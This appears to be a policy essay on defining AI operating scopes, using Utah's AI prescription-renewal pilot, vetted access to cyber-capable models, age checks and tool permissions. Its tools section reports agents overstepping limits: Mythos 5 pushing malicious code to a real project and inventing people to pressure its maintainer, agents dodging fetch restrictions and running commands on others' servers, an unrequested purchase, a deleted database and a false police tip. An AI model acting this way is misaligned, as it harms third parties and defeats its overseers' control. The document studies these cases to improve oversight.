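A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares these details with a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and any change in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist can refer the renewal to one.

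The agreement also widens the system's autonomy in stages:

| Stage | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every AI decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Doctronic's agreement resembles a drug label far more than anything that accompanies a general chatbot does. A pharmacist can check whether a drug is on its list. Doctronic must report monthly and get written approval to change its protocol. Either side can end the agreement at any time.

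The evidence is less impressive. In its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. But the pilot covers renewals and doesn't permit the system to diagnose new conditions. Perrone reports that the company's own scientists wrote the study and that nobody had independently reviewed it. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. Utah in effect defined the scope first and is using the pilot to collect the evidence, while doctors check every renewal.

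Results from the first five months were encouraging, though Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and the data came from Doctronic's physicians. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, and either the first or a second doctor agreed with 97%. For roughly two of every 100 requests, the system recommended a renewal that neither doctor supported. When the system declined to renew and referred the case on clinical grounds, doctors considered it overly cautious 31% of the time. The state has begun an independent review.

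Even if the first stage's 250 patients came through without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. With 192 drugs covered, the first stage would also average little more than one patient per drug, rising to six or seven after the second stage. This may be adequate evidence for the general procedure of checking a prescription and asking questions, but it can't show that the system handles each drug safely. The agreement specifies which rates to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass mark for moving to the next stage.

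A list of drugs also omits much of what makes a renewal dangerous. Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, gave the example of a patient on blood thinners who has since developed a stomach ulcer. The drug is on the list and the prescription is genuine, but the renewal could cause serious bleeding. The system is supposed to catch this by asking about new medical problems, but it will miss an ulcer that the patient doesn't mention or know about. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to a patient's existing health record, which would help if the patient didn't mention a diagnosed ulcer, but not if the patient didn't know about it.

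Smith and the other board members learned about the pilot from the news. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter urging the state to suspend the programme, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state kept the programme running and later set up a joint working group with the board. It also removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. Because the scope was written down, the state could withdraw a doubtful use without stopping the others, as with Waymo's freeway ban.

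Seven months into the pilot, the system was still in the first stage. The company hopes to add drugs later, including some for diabetes. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) describes other pilots that Utah has meanwhile approved, by Legion, Nolla and August AI, alongside Doctronic's. Legion, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, has its own agreement, so the state did not treat Doctronic's results as permission for another company's system.

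### Whether the limit applies to the model

Utah's agreement covers Doctronic's renewal service and explicitly excludes everything else the company offers. Doctronic also runs a free chatbot that discusses health problems with anyone, and it had handled more than 14 million chats by the time of the application. The drug list does not limit what that chatbot, or whatever model it runs on, can discuss.

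The renewal service can have a narrow scope because it ends in an action that software can check. Before a prescription reaches a pharmacy, ordinary software can compare the drug's name with a list and block anything that isn't on it, even if a user has tricked the model. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, outside testers found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, but hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation. With ChatGPT Health, the possible harm comes from the text itself. If the model tells someone that their chest pain is nothing to worry about, there is no later step at which software could block that advice.

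A provider can filter out such answers before they reach the user. This may work well for a few distinct subjects, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already passes questions about some topics to a less capable model. Intended uses are harder to separate by topic. A nurse, a student and a patient in distress might all ask, in the same words, how much venlafaxine is dangerous. The filter may also be missing from another product built on the same model.

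Even for a product, an approval has to specify which changes the company may make without new tests, as well as the task. Doctronic's proposal provides for continuous improvement, including training that uses clinical outcomes, and Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would make the system less cautious without changing the task or the drug list. The doctors' earlier agreement rates would then describe a version that patients no longer use.

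Khlaaf's argument is therefore strongest when applied to products. An assessor can approve a renewal service for certain drugs, or a contract checker for certain contracts, if the surrounding software restricts the model to that work. An assessor can also test the model alone for abilities that matter in many uses, such as hacking, but a list of approved tasks wouldn't prevent the model from being used for other tasks. OpenAI could narrow ChatGPT Health's scope by replacing the open text box with a few fixed functions, such as explaining uploaded blood test results. Users would then lose the ability to ask about anything else, which is much of why they use a general chatbot.

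## User populations: who may use the model

Doctronic's renewal service is only for Utah residents who already have a prescription. The provider of a general-purpose model can also restrict who uses it, even if nobody can list the tasks the model will perform. The provider can admit only vetted professionals, set a minimum age or cap the number of users. Vetting mainly reduces deliberate misuse. An age limit protects younger people, who are more likely than older users to be hurt by the same answer, and a cap limits how often a rare failure happens.

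### One model, two sets of safeguards

The latest versions of Fable and Mythos, which came out on 9 November, are still one model with two sets of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Anthropic separates the two because the same skills serve defenders and attackers. A security team may need to write a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, to prove that the flaw is serious. An attacker needs the same program to break in. In biology, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) points out that developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic found in tests that Fable 5 could give someone trying to make a bioweapon "significant uplift".

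Fable's safeguards rely on classifiers, small AI systems that flag risky requests and send them to a less capable model. When Fable 5 launched, they flagged almost all biology questions. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, and about 85% fewer biology questions were sent to the other model. The next version, described in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, could also search software for vulnerabilities, but requests to write exploits still went to another model. The public could therefore do more with Fable, although the limit on who could use it hadn't changed. A scope defined only as "general public, with safeguards" would not have reflected either change.

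The safeguards have little effect on performance in most other work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research tasks.

### How Anthropic vets security professionals

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Each includes Mythos and the cheaper Opus and Sonnet models, with safeguards adjusted to the tier.

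| Tier | Main work allowed | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

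An independent researcher applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID, such as a passport, describes their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. A company gives its registration number and attests that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys (the passwords its software uses) at least every seven days.

The Red Team tier adds background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Applicants also need evidence of their work. An established testing firm needs only a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability, while a smaller firm might need two certified testers, a year-old business registration and a redacted test report or client reference. Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government.

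Approved users can do work that Fable would hand to another model, but every tier still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, and the biology safeguards stay on. Anthropic also keeps users' data by default to look for misuse. Approval covers security work on the organisation's own systems, and serving clients requires a separate approval. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the model themselves, which prevents one vetted company from reselling access to thousands of unvetted people.

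These checks confirm who someone is and what work they do, but they can't predict what that person will do next. The background checks guard against dishonest employees and the short-lived keys guard against thieves, but companies attest to these controls themselves. On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access also applies to every user in the organisation, whether or not they work in security.

Vetting users can replace a safeguard. The expected number of successful attackers is the number of users, times the share who attempt an attack, times the share of attempts that succeed. As an invented example, suppose Fable has 100 million users, one in a million attempts a serious attack, and safeguards stop 99% of them. One attacker would succeed. The result is the same if Mythos has 10,000 vetted users, one in 10,000 attempts an attack, and every attempt succeeds because there are no safeguards.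 The share of attackers is set a hundred times higher for Mythos because attackers have more reason than most people to apply. If Anthropic removed Fable's safeguards for everyone, 100 attackers would succeed.

Fable has more users but Mythos has fewer safeguards, so neither product's operating scope is simply wider than the other's. Vetting users does little about the model's own mistakes. A careful professional may catch more of them, but may also give the model access to more important systems.

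### When "vetted users" comes to include more people

Anthropic first offered Mythos in April 2026 to a group of organisations that secure critical software, and later added about 150 more. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic went from limiting such a model to a handful of organisations to releasing a public version in less than three months. That version, Fable 5, came out on 9 June. Within days, Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Moon, *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026) to comply with a government order citing national security. Anthropic later restored Mythos to some US organisations with the government's approval.

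Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced the three tiers on 6 October. Since then, a freelance bug hunter with an ordinary paid subscription has been able to apply for Mythos. The assessor accepted fixed criteria, not a list of names, so Anthropic can admit another company that meets them without expanding the scope. Opening the programme to freelancers changes the criteria, so it is an expansion even if every new user passes an identity check. It may still be justified, because the Defense tier keeps safeguards that the higher tiers relax, and independent researchers find many of the flaws that companies miss.

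### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI introduced its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can request access for a team. Liu, who enrolled in OpenAI's programme as a developer, writes in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that Anthropic's programme is similar.

Anthropic's two products share one set of weights, so tests of the model's underlying abilities apply to both. In April 2026 OpenAI offered its most trusted cybersecurity users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that it had trained to refuse less security work. Because this training changed the weights, an assessor would have to check that it affected only the model's refusals. Anthropic's comparison of hacking scores includes a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber.

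For biology, OpenAI asks applicants about their organisation and what they propose to do with the model. Applicants must also prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. This combines a limit on users with a limit on intended use, but the limit on use is much harder to check once someone has access.

### Children

A child who asks a chatbot for friendship usually has no bad intentions, so a filter designed to catch criminals won't help. The danger is that the child may believe a wrong answer or become attached to a character that is always available. As with venlafaxine, evidence from adults isn't enough to show whether the product is safe for children.

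Nearly half of US 9- to 12-year-olds have used an AI chatbot or companion, according to a Common Sense Media survey that the broadcaster OPB reported in October 2026. Some of this use is allowed. Google, for example, lets parents set up its Gemini assistant for children under 13. An assessor who tests a popular chatbot only with adults leaves out a large group of its likely users.

After lawsuits from families, Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited their chat to two hours a day. Teenagers could still use the service to make videos and stories, so the company restricted one function for one group of users without excluding that group altogether. To apply the restriction, it had to know who was under 18.

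### How well age checks work

The simplest age check has users enter a date of birth, which a child can make up. A stronger check compares a selfie with an identity document. It can be accurate, but it excludes people without documents and creates a collection of sensitive images. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers who breached a contractor might have obtained the ID photos of about 70,000 users.

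Software can also estimate age from a face without identifying the person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six such programs in 2024. On visa photographs, the best average error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 in the institute's 2014 test. Errors were usually larger for women's faces.

An average error of three years is a serious problem near an age limit. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, with the same average of 3.1 years for teenagers. A check that admits anyone who looks 18 would let in about 30% of 16-year-olds and turn away 22% of 21-year-olds. Admitting only people who look at least 25 would let in about 1% of 16-year-olds, but 85% of 21-year-olds would have to prove their age in some other way. Newer programs may well be more accurate, but every provider has to choose between these two kinds of error.

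ChatGPT uses a third method, in which OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals such as how long the account has existed, when the person is active and what age they gave. OpenAI has done this since January 2026. If the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the version for under-18s, and an adult can correct the mistake with a selfie. OpenAI can be cautious because an adult wrongly classed as a teenager still has a working chatbot. The opposite error matters more, because a teenager wrongly classed as an adult is outside the scope, and both the user and OpenAI may fail to notice. The same problem arises when a teenager uses a parent's account on the family computer, even if the original check was perfect.

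### From a million conversations to a billion

ChatGPT reached a million users five days after its launch. A chatbot can grow a thousandfold from there without a new tool or any change to its weights. A harm that occurs once per million conversations would happen about once a day at a million conversations a day, and about 1,000 times a day at a billion.

There is a good argument that a thousandfold increase in users isn't a scope expansion. Each user faces the same risk as before, and the total benefit grows with the total risk. A drug label doesn't limit how many patients may take the drug. If a drug is worth taking for one patient with depression, it is normally worth taking for the next million.

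This argument works for harms that fall on separate people who also get the benefits. It fails for harms that society can't accept even once, such as a successful biological weapon attack. Suppose each conversation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of contributing to a disaster. At a million conversations a day, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 0.04%. At a billion a day, it is about 31%. A regulator might accept the first risk but surely not the second.

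Growth can also change the risk per conversation. A company's first million customers may be mostly programmers, while its next hundred million may include more children, people in a mental health crisis and speakers of languages in which the model is less reliable. A larger service attracts more attackers. If millions of people ask the same model which shares to sell on the same morning, its mistakes will be correlated and could together move the market.

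EU law already ties some duties to the number of users. Under the Digital Services Act, an online platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, can be designated as very large and must then assess its systemic risks every year. Utah's pilot also ties its first two stages to numbers of patients.

Whether growth in use counts as an expansion depends on what the assessor certified. If the certificate limits harm per conversation, the system stays within scope as use grows, as long as the mix of users stays similar. If it limits total harm per year, the configuration has to include the number of conversations.

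A regulator could raise a cap on use as evidence of safety accumulates. Suppose it accepts at most ten cases of some harm a day. Three million representative test conversations without a case would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one in a million, which supports a cap of ten million conversations a day. After 300 million conversations without a case, the bound would fall to one in 100 million and the cap could rise to a billion. A large service could collect that evidence within weeks, but only if someone would recognise the harm. If a chatbot wrongly reassures a man with chest pain and he dies, the provider may never find out and would count the conversation as a success.

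## Tools and computer access

The tools dimension of an operating scope covers what a model can read, write, run, buy and send. A model with tools can do harm before anyone has read its output, whereas a chatbot's bad medical advice does harm only if somebody acts on it. Reading includes web pages, files and messages. Writing means changing something, such as a calendar entry or a public web page, and running means starting other programs. Buying and sending are usually the hardest to undo because they involve other people.

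### A tool and the permission to use it

An assistant may be able to open a social media site and read the posts but have no permission to publish any. It may also have permission to publish but no way of reaching the site. The example comes from *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, which is about preventing situations in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. Researchers don't agree on which capabilities would make that possible, or at what level. The Playbook therefore concentrates on three things outside the model that people can already limit:

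- **Deployment context** is the combination of a use and the environment it takes place in. A system that transliterates archive documents for an army and one that helps to aim its weapons share an environment, but only the second is in a high-stakes context.
- **Affordances**, as in Apollo Research's earlier framework, are means of acting on the world, such as an email account or the ability to run code.
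- **Permissions** are what the system is authorised to do with those affordances.

Stix and colleagues would first ask whether the task needs each affordance. If it does, whoever deploys the system should consider every action the affordance makes possible and use permissions to remove as much of the danger as they can. Permissions should follow the principle of least privilege, a standard rule in computer security that gives a program only the access its work requires. A few deployments, such as giving a system direct control of nuclear weapons, should be refused regardless of the safeguards.

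Tools and permissions are well suited to defining an operating scope because an assessor can list them without first determining everything the model can do. But a "permission" can be either a technical limit or an instruction. If a calendar service issues the assistant a key that only allows reading, nothing the model produces can change an appointment. If the assistant instead has a key that allows everything and an instruction not to change anything, it is still able to change appointments.

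The Playbook mentions two failures of the weaker arrangement, in which a system is trained or told not to do something but still has the technical means to do it. OpenAI's agent Operator bought something for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before making purchases. Another system deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code.

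### A calendar, an email account and a computer

A list of approved tools is the obvious way to write this part of a scope. How much the list limits depends on what is on it:

| | Read-only calendar | Email account | Computer with internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Appointments | Years of messages and attachments | Files and most of the web |
| Write | Nothing | Drafts, deletions, perhaps forwarding rules | Files, web forms, public code |
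| Run | Nothing | Nothing directly | Almost any program |
| Buy | Nothing | Whatever a seller will supply on an emailed order | Whatever a saved card or open account allows |
| Send | Nothing | Messages to anyone | Messages, files and data to anyone |

An assessor can list nearly everything that could go wrong when a model has access to a calendar. The model might misread a date, or a stranger might send an invitation containing hostile instructions. If the model has no other tools, those instructions can at worst make it mislead its user.

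The email account is harder to restrict because the recipients have tools of their own. An agent that can't run a program can ask a colleague to run one. Permissions help because software can let the agent write drafts but not send them, or can check each recipient against a list, much as Doctronic's service checks the name of a drug. But it can't easily check whether a message to an approved recipient is true.

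An agent can also do more with email if it has a browser. Many websites let anyone who can read a mailbox reset the passwords of accounts registered to it, so an agent with both tools could log in to shopping or social media accounts that its user never meant to connect.

A list of approved tools does little to limit an agent once the list includes a full computer. The agent can install new programs from the command line, where people control a computer by typing instructions. It can also open any website in a browser, and each website, such as a bank's, is in effect another tool. Suppose an assessor approves a calendar, an email account, a search engine and a computer. The first three add almost nothing, since the agent can open them all in the computer's browser if the user is logged in. The assessor therefore has to consider what the agent can reach through the computer as well as the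 four listed tools. The Playbook recommends working out every action that a tool makes possible, but nobody can do that for a browser.

Models can get around narrower limits too. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) described cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic found that these cases had minimal real-world impact. They still matter for a written scope, because an agent that was supposed to read a website ran commands on someone else's machine.

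### Accounts that users connect

Companies now sell agents whose tools depend on which accounts the customer connects. OpenAI's personal agents, Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through those accounts, Fortune reported in December 2026 in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. OpenAI launched Dots in September for its more expensive plans and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its competing agent, Muse, in a month and a half, the broadcaster CNA reported in October.

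The provider of an agent that connects to other services can't test each customer's configuration. If an agent can connect to 20 services, and each can be absent, read-only or fully open, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible configurations. New websites and account types add more without any change by the provider.

Scope also tends to expand in small steps. A user might connect a calendar in the first week, a mailbox in the second and a shopping account in the third, each time to get one thing done. By the third week, the agent reads strangers' messages, has private data and can spend money, a combination that the user may never have considered and that Meta's Rule of Two allows only with supervision.

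Stix and colleagues worry that advanced systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access. An agent could gain much of the same access without manipulation. If it truthfully says that it could book a table if it had access to the user's mailbox, the user has a good reason to connect the mailbox.

Whether connecting an account counts as a scope expansion depends on what the provider assessed. If OpenAI accepted the risk of Dots with any account, the user stays inside the scope, but the scope is so wide that it's very hard to support with evidence. If OpenAI accepted the risk only for a calendar and a mailbox, a user who adds a bank account has left the scope, probably without knowing it had a boundary. A provider could avoid this by offering only connections it has tested, with permissions fixed in advance, and by blocking log-ins to other services through the agent's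 browser, but it would lose customers who want an agent because it can use everything they use. Stix and colleagues recognise this as a weakness of their scheme, since limiting what a system can reach also limits how useful it is, and commercial pressure favours wider access.

### Internet access in a test of hacking skills

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave several models open internet access during a hacking exercise so that they could download the software they needed. This access was much broader than the task required. In the exercise, an agent has to find a protected piece of data on a "cyber range", a simulated company network. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two ranges.

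In ten of the runs, agents used that access against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that several cases came close to causing it.

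The agents did all this without leaving the isolated machines AISI had given them, using a connection that AISI had deliberately opened. As with Waymo's freeway failures, checking the scope would not have revealed the behaviour, because "internet access" was on the list of approved tools. AISI noticed on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when a general security monitor flagged traffic going through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. AISI then ended all the runs within an hour.

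One agent also left public messages with instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had created. Later agents on the same exercise found and used them. AISI had set up each run with the same tools, but the later agents also had resources from the first agent that AISI had not provided.

The same connection had seemed an acceptable risk with earlier models, and AISI admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. This is a problem for any scheme that limits tools and permissions to avoid arguments about capabilities. The Playbook presents its approach as a complement to work on capabilities and recommends reassessment whenever the risk profile changes. A new model is a new configuration, so it should count as such a change.

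### How much an instruction would have helped

AISI had not told the agents to stay off other people's systems. It acknowledges in its technical report, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". AISI had also misconfigured the task in a number of runs, which led agents to conclude wrongly that they could solve it only by going beyond its intended limits. But some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

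In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later tested whether better information would have changed the model's behaviour. On long tasks, the scaffold periodically replaces the record of the work so far with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious code was submitted and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns, using a simulator to supply every response so that nothing would reach the real internet.

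Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 such additions. Yet after about four additions, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered more often than not that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope.

An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a developer would normally put such an instruction in the prompt, where a model might follow it more reliably. Still, if an agent works on thousands of tasks, a written prohibition that fails even 3% of the time is a poor substitute for blocking the connection.

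Newer models may need less restraint. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Safe, as They See It* that in Anthropic's own replays, its newer models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. Anthropic doubts that the newer models did better because they recognised a test, but AISI is less sure, since those models mention being evaluated far more often. If recognising a test did lower the rates, they are weak evidence of what the models would do with the same tools outside a test.

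### A false tip to the police

The second incident involved a much smaller model and no hacking. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". On 18 July 2026 it reached a page about an unsolved homicide with a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. The police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

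Unlike AISI, Anthropic had given its model a list of prohibitions. Claude was never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, make a purchase or submit anything destructive. The list didn't mention submitting forms in general. A false witness statement is arguably destructive, since it could waste a detective's time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. But whoever wrote the list was probably thinking of deleted data, so a small model had to decide for itself whether the prohibition also covered a false statement.

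Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

### What a written limit would have had to say

The instruction "Submit no forms" would have prevented the police tip if the model had obeyed it. It would also have ruled out a lot of harmless work, since even the search box on a library's website is a form. "Submit nothing that a person will act on" is closer to what Anthropic presumably wanted, but the model would have to predict what happens to each form after sending it, and software can't check that prediction.

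A list of permitted actions fails more safely than a list of forbidden ones. An agent can carry out a dangerous action that was left off the forbidden list, possibly without anyone noticing for two months, whereas leaving a useful action off the permitted list means the agent gets stuck and somebody complains. Anthropic could have allowed Haiku to open pages and follow links, and used ordinary software to block it from sending data to any site outside a short list. That would have made it harder to practise varied tasks on random websites, which was the purpose of the exercise. Using saved copies of the pages would have kept most of the variety while preventing submitted forms from reaching the police.

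In the AISI test, the rule "use the internet only to download software" would have excluded the attack on the open-source project. A list of approved websites might not have, because the agent acted through GitHub, where programmers both publish and discuss software. The limit would have to allow downloading but not posting. Even downloading can leak private data, because an agent can include the data in the address it requests. AISI could have copied the usual hacking software onto a machine inside the range and cut the internet connection, but it might then have underestimated a model that would have found something better online.

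AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun monitoring evaluations as they run, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In its incident report, AISI promised to require staff to justify internet access each time. The Playbook's first question about any affordance is likewise whether it is justified. AISI (2026) also concluded that an evaluation environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

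The written limit must also match the real configuration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. In the worst case, Brinsa reports, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, then used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a company's live database. An assessor should therefore try to connect to the internet from inside the system before accepting a claim that it has no internet access.

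For a personal assistant of the kind that OpenAI and Meta sell, a usable limit might look like this:

| | Written limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The user's calendar, new email and public web pages | Read-only keys, with no saved log-ins in the browser |
| Write | Calendar entries and email drafts | Keys that allow nothing else |
| Run | Programs on an isolated machine | No network connection from that machine |
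| Buy | Up to $50 a day from ten named shops | A payment card with those restrictions |
| Send | Email to people the user has already written to | A filter on recipients, and a block on web forms |

Another person could check every line, and none of them depends on the model following instructions. Most of the limits can also be ranked by how narrow they are, since $50 a day is narrower than $500 and ten shops is narrower than all shops. Connecting a bank account would visibly change the scope, because somebody would have to issue a new key.

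The assistant could still do damage within these limits. For example, it could tell the user's employer that the user has resigned. The recipient filter would allow the message because the user has written to the employer before, and only a person who read it before it was sent could stop it.

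## Autonomy level

Requiring a person to read an assistant's emails before they are sent limits the assistant's autonomy. "Autonomy" can mean what a model can do unaided, what it is permitted to do unaided, or how much people actually supervise it. Any of these can change while the others stay the same.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes autonomy as an agent's ability to operate without external guidance. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures this ability by giving models tasks and estimating how long each would take a human expert. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, although models still do worse than people on work that needs judgement.

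A model that could work alone for a week may still need a person to approve every command before the scaffold runs it. Permission can also change while ability stays the same. In Utah's prescription pilot, for example, doctors are due to review fewer renewals as the system handles more patients.

How closely an agent is supervised depends on what people do with its approval requests. Two offices may run the same agent with the same settings but supervise it differently, because staff in one read each request while staff in the other approve requests without paying much attention.

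An operating scope can directly limit what a model is permitted to do, since the provider can write the limit into the scaffold. But providers usually require approval because they expect a person to notice mistakes, so the evidence behind the scope also depends on supervision.

### Five levels, defined by what the user does

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) has the best-developed scale for AI agents. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, so the scale measures permission. To show that the level can change while ability and tools stay fixed, the paper uses the example of one agent that can use a browser, run code and write documents. At every level, the user asks it for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

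| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports while the user plans and runs the project |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan for the user to edit, then shares the work; the user can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | Does the work itself, but asks which literature to explore and what the user wants |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it gets stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential |
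| 5 | Observer | Does everything; the user can only read a log or press an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it can be highly autonomous if it processes figures all day with nobody watching. This is a good reason for an operating scope to treat tools and autonomy as separate dimensions.

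### Who would certify a level

The same essay proposes autonomy certificates, digital documents that would state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its technical specifications (such as its model, prompts and tools) and its environment. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

A third party would issue an agent's autonomy certificate. Feng and colleagues suggest a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. The developer would supply a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", modelled on a safety case, which has to show that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests and either grant the certificate or ask for a new version of the agent or the case. If the developer later changed the agent's specifications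 or environment, such as by adding a tool that can alter a database, it would have to renew the certificate. A minor update could go through a faster review.

The proposed testing method is an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and it counts as level 5 if it reaches the required success rate. If it doesn't, a person or another AI system gives it a little help, such as approvals, and more in each later round until it passes. The issuer works out the level from a record of the help.

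This procedure partly measures ability, which the scale was supposed to leave out. An agent that keeps failing until a person does half the work would look like a level 2 agent, even though its scaffold might let it continue and send wrong invoices without asking anyone. An issuer would also have to check what the agent can do when nobody answers its questions.

### Driving levels come with road conditions

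Scales like this are old, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale for controlling undersea vehicles remotely. The best known is now the one for cars in SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, the system does all the driving within a limited domain. The person can stop watching the road but must take over when alerted by the system.

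A driving level describes a feature rather than the whole car, and *Driving Automation Definitions* pairs it with an operational design domain. For example, California limits a Mercedes-Benz Level 3 freeway system to 40 mph, so at 60 mph on the same road, the person has to drive. A regulator would learn little from "Level 3" without knowing that limit.

Feng and colleagues also tie their certificates to an environment, but their example is a computer with a web browser. That limits the situations an agent can encounter far less than road conditions limit those a car can encounter.

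The levels in the driving standard also depend on how the manufacturer divides the job between the system and the person. A Level 2 feature is still Level 2 if the driver falls asleep and nobody is watching the road. Many cars therefore check that the driver is holding the wheel or looking ahead.

### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains some of the best data on what happens after release. It draws on a sample of 998,481 tool calls (individual uses of a tool) by software that customers had built on Anthropic's models, and on data from Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent for writing and running programs, including an analysis of 500,000 sessions. The tool calls cover a wide range of uses, but Anthropic can see them only as isolated actions, whereas it can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish.

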